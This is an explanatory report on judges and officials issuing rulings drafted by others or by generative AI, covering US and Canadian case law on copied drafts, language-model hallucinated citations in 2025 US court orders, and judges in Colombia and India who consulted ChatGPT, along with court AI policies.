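# Judges and officials who issue decisions drafted by generative AI

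## How official decisions are drafted, signed and reviewed

On Friday, December 3, 1999, Alabama prosecutors gave a trial court an 89-page draft ruling against Doyle Lee Hamm, a death row prisoner. The judge adopted it word for word the following Monday, and the signed copy still had "Proposed" in its title. *The Ghost in the Courtroom* (Ulate, 2019), a study of rulings that prosecutors wrote for judges, recounts the case.

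Judges and officials have long signed text that other people wrote. Since 2023, some of them, in several countries, have signed text partly written by a chatbot, and some of those rulings contained invented cases, quotations or facts. A chatbot can produce a reasoned draft, which is AI-written text that states an outcome and the facts, law and reasons offered for it, ready for signature. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, call the emerging practice the "simulated judgments" model, in which software helps produce the opinion while the human judge keeps final control and responsibility. It is hard to determine how much control the judge really keeps, especially for outsiders.

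### Who writes and who signs

Federal judges in the United States usually have law clerks, often lawyers early in their careers, who research and draft for them. Judges may also take on law students as interns. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) lists writing findings of fact, orders and opinions, as well as checking citations, among a clerk's duties. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025) gives an example of a drafting routine in which the clerk prepares an outline, the judge comments on it, and the clerk then writes a draft.

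Most state judges have less help. According to Ulate, the country has about 30,000 state judges and 1,700 federal judges, but only a little over 15,000 law clerks. Stroud (2025), a judge on North Carolina's appeals court, writes in *What the Court of Appeals Wants You to Know About Drafting Orders* that only the state's business courts generally have clerks, and that other trial judges may each handle hundreds or thousands of cases a year. So after ruling aloud in court, a judge asks the lawyer for one side, usually the winner, to write a proposed order, which is a draft ruling for the judge to sign. Sometimes the only guidance the lawyer gets is "Your motion is allowed; please prepare an order." The law-review article *Unoriginal Sin* describes such requests as well established, and busy courts value them because they move cases along.

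Agencies also divide the work. A caseworker in a local office typically makes the first decision on a claim, and a more senior official hears any appeal. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, staff attorneys review the facts of each appeal and assist, but only law judges can issue a decision, according to the Board's *Gateway to VA Appeals*.

The signature turns a draft into a legal act. In North Carolina, a civil judgment takes effect once it is written down, signed by the judge and filed with the clerk of court. The written text then generally prevails over what the judge said at the hearing. Signing also makes the judge responsible for the contents. The state's Court of Appeals held in 2015 that an order is the trial court's responsibility "no matter who physically prepares the draft".

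The judge must decide the case but need not write any of the decision. In a 2013 case about ending a mother's parental rights, which Stroud uses as a warning, the trial judge told the child-welfare agency's lawyer to draft findings while still thinking about the result. The Court of Appeals held that the judge had not yet ruled. The court noted that a judge may properly ask a lawyer for a draft after reaching a decision and listing the findings to include.

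That order of events also matters with AI. An official who decides first and then asks a chatbot to write up the decision has delegated the drafting and perhaps some research, but one who lets the system choose the outcome or the reasons has delegated judgment. The official may examine those reasons carefully before signing, or may rubber-stamp them, which means approving them without independent examination.

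### The duty to give reasons

The legal duty to give reasons requires a decision to state grounds that the parties and a higher court can examine. American common law never gave parties a general right to a written opinion, as Ulate notes, but narrower rules require reasons in many cases. A federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state the findings of fact and the conclusions of law separately. Some state constitutions require judges to give reasons. Federal agencies that refuse a written application must usually give at least a brief explanation.

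Having to write reasons makes the decision-maker think. The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual* (2013) describes preparing an opinion as a discipline that forces judges to clarify their reasoning and test whether the precedents support it. A federal appeals court made the same point in 1987, when it criticised a bankruptcy judge for letting one party write the opinion. The court said that the process of writing leads to "stronger, sounder judicial rulings".

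Reasons also help the losing party understand why it lost, see whether the judge dealt with its arguments, and decide whether an appeal is worth the money. Ulate argues that much of this benefit disappears when the explanation comes from the opposing party.

A judge's reasons also let a higher court check the result. American appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they leave findings of fact alone unless the findings are clearly wrong. Appeal judges defer on the assumption that the trial judge weighed the evidence. If someone else wrote the findings and the judge only signed them, the appeal court may be deferring to a judge who never weighed the evidence.

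A decision drafted by someone else or by AI can still explain the outcome to the losing party and give the appeal court reasons to review. The text alone does not show whether it made the judge think about the case.

### Two rulings on copied drafts

The US Supreme Court considered a judge's use of findings drafted by the winning party in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a job discrimination case. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining the decision for the plaintiff and asked the plaintiff to expand it into proposed findings and conclusions. The judge let the city object and the plaintiff respond, then adopted the plaintiff's findings with some revisions. The appeals court distrusted findings made this way and examined the record more closely than usual.

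The Supreme Court reversed. It held that findings a judge adopts verbatim are still the court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only for clear error. The justices disliked the practice and acknowledged that lawyers who know they have won may overreach and exaggerate. But this judge had supplied a framework, heard the other side and produced a final text that differed considerably from the draft, so the Court decided that the findings represented the judge's own conclusions.

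The mention of circumstances left room for exceptions, and one came up within the year. A bankruptcy judge had allowed a claim of $158,401 for restaurant advertising by attaching the creditor's memorandum to a short order and adopting the memorandum's factual statements. Flaum (1985), in *In the Matter of X-cel, Inc*, wrote for a federal appeals court that *Anderson* ruled out a fresh review of the record. The court still sent the case back for new findings, because it could not tell which of the statements the judge had adopted and because the memorandum mixed facts with scorn for the other side. In 2004 another federal appeals court read *Anderson* as covering findings of fact and conclusions of law but not whole opinions, and reversed a judge who had signed an opinion drafted by a party with only minor changes. Tennessee's Supreme Court set two conditions in 2014. The findings must accurately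 reflect the trial court's decision, and the record must not create doubt that the deliberation was the court's own. The Tennessee Court of Appeals has since extended these conditions to other kinds of case.

Appeal courts can disapprove of a judge's copying and still uphold the order. In Hamm's case, one appeal judge said at the hearing that nobody could have gone through 89 pages in a day. The court criticised the copying in a footnote but upheld the order, under a standard of review that gives state courts wide deference. In another death penalty case, *Jefferson*, a judge signed a ruling that contained invented material before chatbots could supply it. The ruling relied on an affidavit from a person nobody had contacted, and no such affidavit was in evidence.

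Canada's leading case is *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. A child had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge found a hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable for $4 million. The judge had taken 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' written submissions without acknowledgment. The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that the judge had reached independent conclusions.

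The Supreme Court disagreed. It presumed that judges do what they have sworn to do, and held that whoever attacks the judgment must rebut that presumption. According to the summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013), the test is whether the copying would convince a reasonable, informed observer that the judge never really considered the case and reached no independent, impartial decision on it. Copying matters only as possible evidence of that failure, so taking credit for someone else's prose is not a ground for setting a judgment aside. This trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions and stated the final conclusions in his own words, which was enough. But the court added, in a passage that appears in BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court of Canada*, that putting reasons into one's own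 words helps to ensure independent thought and is the best practice in complex, disputed cases.

The complaint about the process failed, but the justices then reviewed the copied reasons on their merits, as in an ordinary appeal, and found serious errors, mostly about what had caused the injury. They cleared four of the five defendants and left one doctor liable for failing to obtain the mother's informed consent.

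In *Anderson* and *Cojocaru*, the courts looked for signs of independent thought, such as changes to the draft or arguments that the judge rejected. Those signs were visible because the source text was in the court file, where anyone could compare it with the judgment. A chatbot's draft normally leaves no such record. The losing side also gets no chance to object to the draft before the judge signs, whereas the city in *Anderson* did object. A chatbot has the advantage over the winning party's lawyer of having no client to favour, but that does not help anyone reconstruct what the judge did.

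### How a language model produces a draft

A large language model is the software behind a chatbot. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text by having it predict, again and again, what comes next, and they then train it further to follow instructions. Producing a draft ruling takes a few steps:

1. The judge, clerk or official types an instruction and may attach documents from the case.
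2. The model calculates, for every word or piece of a word it could write next, how probable that piece is given all the text so far.
3. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete.

On its own, a language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, without looking anything up. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page, a year), and a model that has learned the pattern can fill it in whether or not the case exists. The most probable citation for a famous case is usually correct, but on an obscure point of law many citations may be about equally probable, and the model may write one that matches no real case. False content that a language model presents as real is called a hallucination. A fabricated authority is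 a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist or does not say what the draft claims.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem by having the model write its answer from source documents. The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The search can still miss the passage that matters, and the model can misread what it gets, add to it, or treat a minor authority as binding.

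An AI draft can go wrong even when it is based on real documents. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, describes in *Judging AI* (2025) loading about a thousand documents from a voting-rights trial into a commercial retrieval tool and asking it to draft findings and conclusions on one claim. Rodriguez had already published the real ruling and kept it out of the tool. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant, and the rest dealt with other claims and even with parties no longer in the case. The draft applied the same constitutional test as the real ruling, but Rodriguez suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs. Rodriguez was impressed by the specific and accurate examples the tool produced in response to a longer, narrower request for facts alone.

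That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that much stronger ones have replaced, so the share of useful pages is out of date. The suspicion about the briefs is less dated, because a draft can give the right answer for a reason that appears nowhere in its text.

### Scores, drafts and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it oneself would have shown it was wrong. Research on how strongly it affects officials is relevant here because courts and agencies used algorithms well before chatbots, mostly to produce risk scores. These are numbers or categories, such as a predicted chance of reoffending, that come without written reasons for the decision.

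Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A risk score might read "Failure to appear: 5 out of 6". A reasoned draft for the same defendant might read: "Release is refused. The defendant missed two court dates last year and has no fixed address. No condition short of detention would secure attendance."

A judge given a numerical score still has to decide what it means for the person and, where the law requires reasons, come up with them. An AI-drafted ruling already contains a conclusion and reasons, so a tired judge with forty files can simply sign it. It also reads like any other ruling, whereas a score usually shows that an algorithm was involved.

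A draft makes claims that a conscientious judge can check, which a bare score of five does not. The file will show, for example, whether the defendant missed two court dates. Omissions are harder to catch. If the defendant was in hospital on one of those dates and the draft leaves this out, every sentence in it may still be true. Rodriguez warns that judges may become "anchored" to an AI response, but also points out that a judge inclined to copy could always have copied the winning side's brief. AI may change how often that temptation arises and how easily anyone notices the copying.

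### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on AI-drafted decisions comes from sources that answer rather different questions.

- Case reports, meaning rulings, complaints and news stories about particular decisions, can establish that something happened and how. They cannot give a rate. Most come to light because a citation turned out to be false, and an AI draft with sound citations gives nobody a reason to look.
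- Official rules show what courts and agencies allow, forbid or want disclosed, but not whether anyone complies.
- Appeal rulings show what becomes of a decision once its use of AI is in the open, and disciplinary rulings show what becomes of the judge. Both start from the cases that someone caught.
- Surveys are the most direct way to estimate how common the practice is. They depend on who replies and how candidly, and "using AI" can mean anything from a database search to a full draft judgment.
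- Field trials measure speed, quality or the override rate (the share of cases in which the official departs from what the system recommended) in real work. A low override rate is ambiguous, since good recommendations and rubber-stamping both produce one.
- Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for example by planting an error in a draft and comparing people who see the draft with people who see only a score. The price is realism: the cases are often invented, the participants may not be judges, and nobody goes to jail.

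## Fabricated material in American court orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations, people or evidence, and a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling that relied on fake cases. The federal judges later explained in writing how the false text had entered the official case record, but only because a senator asked them to.

### The CorMedix opinion

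Shareholders of the drug company CorMedix sued it in federal court in New Jersey, claiming it had lied about one of its products. The company asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the suit. On June 30, 2025, the court docketed an opinion denying that request.

Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent the judge a list of errors, described in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The opinion gave the wrong outcome for three earlier cases, all of which had gone against the shareholders. It attributed at least five quotations to rulings that do not contain them. It also quoted CorMedix's chief executive as saying that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", and quoted the company on its readiness for approval, though nobody had alleged that either statement was made. These invented statements bore directly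 on the lawsuit, which was about what the company had told its investors.

Some of the false quotations were plausible. A judge in a securities case could easily have written "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive," and a reader who knew the field would have had no reason to doubt it without opening the cited case.

Neals withdrew the opinion the day after Lichtman wrote, with a docket note that it had been "entered in error". By then lawyers in another securities suit had cited it to support their own case, and they had to withdraw the citation. Neals issued a new opinion on August 19, again refusing to dismiss the original suit.

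Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals on October 6. Grassley (2025) asked whether anyone in the judge's chambers had used AI, what review the opinion had gone through and why it had disappeared from the docket. Neals (2025) replied two weeks later through the Administrative Office of the US Courts.

According to the letter, a law student intern used ChatGPT to research the case. The intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Drafts in Neals's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool, but this early draft went onto the docket without them. Neals called the release "human error".

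The problem could have been caught at three points. Whoever put the intern's research into the draft could have opened the cited cases. The draft could then have gone through the review that was skipped. At filing, someone could still have confirmed that it was the final version. Neals's letter does not say who filed the draft or whether the judge had read it.

The letter also does not explain the invented company statements. Legal research finds cases, but those two quotations concerned the facts, so more of the draft may have come from ChatGPT than the word "research" suggests.

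Neals's ban on generative AI in research and drafting was originally spoken. It is now in writing and covers all clerks and interns. Neals says the review process is also stricter, but does not describe the changes. A written ban is easier to enforce, but the intern broke the spoken one and no one in chambers noticed before the opinion was issued.

The August opinion does mention the withdrawn one, contrary to Grassley's complaint. Neals pointed to a footnote saying that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. The footnote does not mention AI or false quotations.

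### The Mississippi restraining order

Judge Henry Wingate's temporary restraining order of July 20, 2025, contained cruder mistakes. It briefly stopped Mississippi from enforcing House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, while the court considered a lawsuit by teachers, students and others.

The fullest list of the errors comes from the federal appeals court that took the case away from Wingate in October 2026, and *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) summarises it. Wingate's order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case. They included the Mississippi Library Association and a student group at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The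 order attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in its text, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It cited declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who do not appear in the record. It also stated without evidence that three universities or colleges had already cancelled diversity programmes because of the law.

Catching most of this took no legal research. The plaintiffs' names are in the complaint, and a text search of the law would have shown that the four phrases were missing. Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, as Corder (2025), in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law*, reported. The next two weeks went as follows:

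- **July 22:** The state attorney general's office, after consulting the plaintiffs, files a motion listing the errors.
- **July 23:** Wingate grants the motion, removes the order from the docket and puts a corrected one in its place, without explanation. The replacement carries a filing stamp of July 20, although Wingate signed it on July 22.
- **July 28:** The attorney general asks Wingate to explain the errors and to put the original back on the docket, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.
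- **August 1:** Wingate refuses. The judge calls the errors "clerical", cites a rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes and oversights, and writes "No further explanation is warranted", as ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reported.

Later that month Wingate replaced the restraining order with a longer-lasting injunction.

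Grassley wrote to Wingate on the same day he wrote to Neals. In the letter (Grassley, 2025), he objected to the word "clerical" and contrasted Wingate's refusal to explain the errors in the court's own order with another case assigned to Wingate. A month earlier, a magistrate judge in that case had required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief.

Wingate (2025) explained the errors on October 21, again through the Administrative Office. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that answers questions with links to its sources, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft then went onto the docket without the usual review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

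Wingate wrote that "clerical" in the August order meant that staff had failed to confirm some information, and that the core legal reasoning and the result were unaffected. That is hard to accept for all of the errors. To grant a restraining order, a court needs grounds for thinking that the plaintiffs will suffer harm without it, and cancelled programmes at three institutions would be evidence of such harm.

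A Perplexity spokesperson told FedScoop that the company never claims complete accuracy and advises all users to check the tool's work (*Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*). By the company's own measure, the tool had been 1.84% inaccurate that day. If that rate applied to each statement independently, a legal draft with 50 statements would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one false one.

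The replacement order still cited a nonexistent federal appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate's October letter does not mention it.

The replacement order still cited a fake case, which weakens the letter's explanation that a draft was accidentally released before review. Chambers issued the replacement after the state had pointed out serious errors and someone in chambers had gone back to the text. In its motion, the state had complained of wrong parties, unsupported allegations, misquoted terms and missing declarations. Chambers appears to have fixed those errors without checking the citations.

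Wingate's new rules require a second law clerk to review every draft independently before the judge sees it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printing rule would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would have found no case to print. It would not have caught the wrong plaintiffs or the missing declarations, because finding those errors requires checking the draft against the case file. Both judges also blamed the filing of the wrong version, but neither letter describes a new check when an order is filed.

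Removing the original order made its errors harder to study. Wingate said that leaving a flawed order on the record might have confused people, especially those without lawyers. The appeals court described itself as "lucky" to have the original, which it could consult only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

Neither letter shows whether the software influenced the outcome. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal in *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk before the clerk starts a draft, so the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. Neither Neals nor Wingate says he did this, but if they did, they delegated the research and drafting and kept the decision. Neals's second opinion reached the same result as the first, which fits equally well whether he made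 up his mind before the intern opened ChatGPT or read the flawed draft and found its conclusion convincing.

### Fake cases in a proposed order

In Georgia, the false text apparently came from one side's lawyer. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), Sufyan Esaam had obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication instead of having the papers delivered to her. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

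The fake cases reached the signed order in two steps:

1. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist.
2. After a hearing, the trial court refused to reopen the divorce. Its order, which apparently came from Lynch as a proposed order, cited two cases. Both were among the seven.

Lynch should have checked the cases before filing them. Shahid's side could have looked them up when the response arrived, and so could the judge before signing the order. The order contained only two of them, so a few minutes of searching would have been enough.

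Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. Lynch ignored the point in the reply brief and cited 15 cases, 11 of which were fake or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the fake cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal.

Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law when the appellant provides no transcript of the hearing, as Shahid had not. The Court of Appeals held that the two fake cases rebutted this presumption. It could not meaningfully review an order that relied on them, so it vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed, payable to Shahid.

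The Court of Appeals did not determine who, "or what", had put the fake cases into the order, because it does not decide disputed facts. It suspected AI but could only speculate. It also did not ask why the trial judge had signed the order.

A murder case the following year supplied the missing confirmation that fabricated citations can enter a court order through a party's AI-drafted proposal. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), a Supreme Court of Georgia decision, concerned an order refusing a new trial to a woman serving a life sentence. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely prepared the order, and the justices asked about nine citations in it that were fake or did not support the point. At the hearing, Leslie said she did not believe they had been in her version. She later acknowledged that she had used AI to draft both the prosecution's briefs and the proposed order,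 and had not checked the citations.

The Supreme Court vacated the order and barred lawyers for either side from writing the new one. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that AI may have written them.

In *Shahid*, the appeal court could trace the fake cases to the lawyer's earlier filing. The parties in the two federal cases had no such filing to check, because the intern and the clerk worked inside chambers.

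### Who catches the errors

All of these errors surfaced because someone had the time, skill and motive to check a ruling. CorMedix had a large law firm, and Mississippi had its attorney general's office. In a Senate speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley worried that the truth might never have come out if the same thing had happened to someone poor or without a lawyer.

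Even after someone finds an error, it is difficult to prove that AI caused it. Scheindlin was "almost certain" that AI had caused the errors in the two federal cases, because she had never heard of a judge or clerk inventing a case name or a quotation. But Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Mississippi Today that it might be virtually impossible to know whether Wingate's staff had used AI. The state asked Wingate directly, without success. Confirmation came only after the head of a Senate committee sent a letter, which few litigants can arrange.

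There is no official count of court orders containing fabricated material. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley in a letter that it does not systematically track nationwide what judges do about filings suspected of involving AI. That statement concerns filings by lawyers and litigants, although *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, took it to mean withdrawn court opinions. The letter gives no figures for judges' own orders.

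These cases, like case reports in general, don't show how common the problem is, and they leave out the drafts that looked clean. If Wingate's clerk had produced a draft with the right parties and real citations but a slanted account of the evidence, the state would have had no obvious sign that AI was involved. Nobody outside chambers would hear about an AI draft that staff corrected before filing.

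The Volokh Conspiracy post recommends that litigants check every ruling that goes against them for hallucinations, because checking costs less than an appeal. Such checks would probably turn up more fake citations.

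## Judges who consulted ChatGPT in Colombia, India and Pakistan

The two American federal judges acknowledged using AI only after a senator wrote to them. Judges in Colombia and India volunteered in their rulings that they had consulted ChatGPT. Two of them printed the questions and replies, so readers can see what the chatbot contributed, at least according to the rulings. Courts in Colombia, India and Pakistan have since tried to define which uses are acceptable.

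### A child's therapy fees in Cartagena

In August 2022 a single mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked her health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's treatment and to pay for his journeys to therapy. When the insurer did not agree, she brought a *tutela*, a fast-track court action that protects constitutional rights. The insurer argued that autism is not in itself a mental disability, so the boy did not qualify for an exemption. A municipal judge ruled for the mother in December, and the insurer appealed.

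A higher judge in the city rejected the appeal on January 30, 2023. Colombia's Constitutional Court later reviewed the case and reproduced much of his ruling in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. The judge first set out his position, the constitutional provisions and a 2016 precedent in which another autistic child's family had won the same relief. He found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's account of her finances, and that the fees kept the boy from care. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and copied in four questions with the replies from the free version of ChatGPT 3.5.

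On March 8, 2024, Constitutional Court staff asked ChatGPT 3.5 the questions again from separate accounts. One person kept the judge's wording, another began each question by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge, and a third claimed to be a law student. The table summarizes the original replies and the first two repeats.

| Question | Reply in the 2023 ruling | Same wording, 2024 | Asked as a judge, 2024 |
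|---|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic child exempt from fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It varies by country | It may depend on the disability, the family's finances and other factors |
| Should courts grant *tutelas* in these cases? | Probably, if the fees are harming the child's right to health | It depends on the country's law and the facts | Possibly, if the fees obstruct access to therapy |
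| Is charging the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases | Staff left this question out by mistake | It could be, if the burden is excessive |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes | Possibly, as courts in many countries have | Yes |

The first reply in the ruling wrongly cited Law 1753, which is a national development plan. The rules on these fees are in a 2004 agreement of the national health council, a 2014 circular and a 2016 ministry resolution. The judge had written that he used the replies after corroborating them. He told the Constitutional Court that the text matched what he "intuitively" recognised as the direction of its case law. This check can catch a wrong conclusion, but it will miss a wrong citation if the conclusion is right.

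None of the 2024 replies to the first question repeated the plain yes or mentioned Law 1753. The Constitutional Court took this as evidence that ChatGPT's answers change over time and with the context the user supplies. Staff ran each version only once, more than a year after the original, so the comparison can't separate the effects of wording, software changes and the ordinary randomness of generated text. Whatever the cause, another judge asking the same question on another day could have read that the answer depends on the country.

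### Why the ruling stood

A selection panel first passed over the case, but the Constitutional Court took it up because two of its justices and the national ombudsman's office pressed for a review. The court asked whether the boy's case had gone before a judge or a machine, and whether the reasons in the ruling were genuine. Colombian law guarantees a "natural judge", the competent judge whom the law assigns to the case, and the court held that this judge must be human.

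On August 2, 2024, the court ruled that the judge had not violated due process. Its test was whether AI had replaced the judge's own reasoning in interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence, giving reasons and reaching the decision. The court found that it had not, because the judge had done all of that before he turned to ChatGPT. He had said so under oath, and his own ruling set out his reasoning before the ChatGPT material.

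The court also warned that false AI output can make a judgment's reasons false and therefore invalid. It did not overturn the Cartagena ruling over Law 1753, presumably because the precedent and the findings about the family's finances supported the result without that law. The justices upheld most of the decision and extended the boy's paid transport beyond therapy sessions to his other medical appointments.

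They still called the judge's use of ChatGPT improper. He had protected the family's privacy by leaving names and medical records out of his questions, but he had fallen short on two other principles:

- **Transparency.** Announcing the use and printing the exchange was not enough. A judge must also explain how the tool works and what its limits are, why the case calls for it, and what place its output has in the decision.
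- **Responsibility.** A judge must understand the tool and verify what it produces. The court objected that the Cartagena questions gave the chatbot hardly any context and were aimed at how to resolve the case.

The court used the second objection to set a rule for what judges may ask a general-purpose chatbot. A judge may ask for descriptive information, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, but must then check the reply. Asking how to resolve a case is inadmissible. The second question in the table, about whether courts should grant these claims, plainly breaks that rule. The other questions are less clear-cut. Whether the law exempts autistic children from fees sounds descriptive, but it was most of the dispute in this case.

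The judge had defended consulting ChatGPT as a way to save drafting time. The court doubted it would, because someone who searches with an unreliable tool and then verifies everything may do the work twice.

The court listed twelve criteria to guide judges in future cases. They include transparency, responsibility, privacy, verification, human control, equality, the prevention of risks and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. The court gave the Superior Council of the Judiciary, which runs the courts, four months to publish guidance, and told judges to apply the criteria in the meantime. The guidance was to permit AI for administration, document management, support work, and correcting or summarising texts. The court also urged the council to find ways to identify rulings in which judges had used AI.

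### A bail order in Punjab and Haryana

Two months after the Cartagena ruling, Justice Anoop Chitkara of India's High Court of Punjab and Haryana quoted ChatGPT while refusing bail to Jaswinder Singh, who was awaiting trial over a 2020 attack in Ludhiana that killed a man. In the "Reasoning" section of the four-page order, *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another* (2023), Chitkara relied on the victims' injuries, a weapon that police had recovered from Singh, and two earlier attempted murder cases against him. Chitkara also held that an accused person who appears to have acted with cruelty should not ordinarily get bail.

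Under a new heading, "Post-reasoning", Chitkara wrote that he wanted to assess the "worldwide view" and had asked ChatGPT, "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

According to the reply, the answer depends on the circumstances and the local law. Judges may be less inclined to grant bail in cases of cruel assault, or may set the amount very high, because the defendant could be dangerous or might flee. The reply included the caveat that defendants are presumed innocent and may get bail even in these cases if they pose neither risk. It cited no case, statute or country, so it showed little about legal opinion worldwide, and lawyers on either side could have used it to support their arguments.

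Chitkara added that the passage was "neither an expression of opinion on the merits of the case" nor something for the trial court to consider. He refused bail and asked the trial court to try to finish the trial by July 31, 2023. A commentary in SCC Online, a legal research service, gave Chitkara credit for disclosing the consultation but said that the first eight paragraphs of his order had apparently already decided the bail application.

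### A dismissed village guard in Manipur

The judge in Manipur used ChatGPT to look for facts the government had failed to supply. Md Zakir Hussain belonged to the Village Defence Force, local volunteers who assist the police. He was on duty in January 2021 when a prisoner escaped, and the district police chief removed him the same day without a hearing. The police held an enquiry six days later and gave some regular officers minor penalties.

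Justice A. Guneshwar Sharma of the Manipur High Court asked the government to explain the procedure for removing a member of the force, but its written reply did not do so. Sharma then felt "compelled to do extra research through Google and ChatGPT 3.5", according to the ruling as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Manipur High Court uses ChatGPT for research to pass order*. News reports describe what the judge was looking for but do not give the exact prompt.

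Sourav (2024) reports in *Manipur HC Relies on ChatGPT Research to Reinstate Dismissed VDF Personnel* that ChatGPT explained how and why Manipur had set up the Village Defence Force (VDF), but gave nothing on its members' conditions of service. Further research found a government memorandum that covered those conditions. It requires the police to notify a member of the charges and let him respond before they act against him.

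The court reinstated Hussain with half his back pay, but the government kept the right to hold a proper enquiry within three months. Imphal Free Press' *Manipur HC sets aside disengagement order of VDF* (2024) dates the court's order to May 23, 2024, while The Hindu gives May 8.

ChatGPT played only a small part in the result, although headlines credited it. Even the memorandum may have mattered less than it appears, since it dates from October 2022, 21 months after the police removed Hussain. The court had a broader ground in an earlier case, *Nasim Bano*, which requires a hearing before a dismissal that damages someone's reputation, even without written rules. The court held that removing Hussain without notice was enough to make the order unlawful.

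The more serious objection in the Manipur case is that the judge gathered facts from outside the case file, where the parties could not test them. The government had little reason to complain about a memorandum it had written and failed to produce, but a description of the force that came only from ChatGPT would have been harder to defend.

### Kerala's policy and later Indian rules

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, became the country's first to adopt a formal AI policy for the courts below it. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists its ten guidelines, which come to this:

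1. Judges and staff must make sure that any AI tool they use at work respects transparency, fairness, accountability and confidentiality.
2. They should avoid cloud-based services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved the tool.
3. They must meticulously verify every legal citation, even one from an approved tool or a legal database that uses AI.
4. A qualified translator or a judge must check AI translations.
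5. Approved tools may help with routine administration, such as scheduling, under constant human supervision.
6. Nobody may use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment.
7. Staff may use an approved tool only for the purpose for which they received it.
8. Courts must keep a detailed audit of every use, recording the tool and how a human verified its output.
9. Judges and staff must attend training.
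10. They must promptly report errors in an approved tool's output to the principal district court, which passes the report to the High Court's IT department.

The Kerala High Court's policy is mandatory, and breaches can lead to disciplinary action, according to the summary in Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*. It also applies to law clerks and interns, which would matter in a case like CorMedix, where an intern had used ChatGPT. India TV's *Kerala High Court bans AI use in judicial decisions* (2025) reports that the policy covers AI-powered legal research databases as well as chatbots such as Gemini and Copilot.

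The second guideline of Kerala's policy bars district judges from using ChatGPT for any question, so they could not copy the Cartagena method. But the policy governs only the district courts, and Chitkara and Sharma both sat on High Courts. Similar rules in their states would not have stopped them from consulting ChatGPT.

The sixth guideline forbids delegating judgment but is less clear about delegating drafting. A judge who decided a case alone and had an approved tool write the reasons could argue that the tool was not used to "arrive at" anything, though a stricter reader would count the reasons as part of the judgment. The seventh guideline may settle the matter in practice, since the courts can decline to supply a drafting tool.

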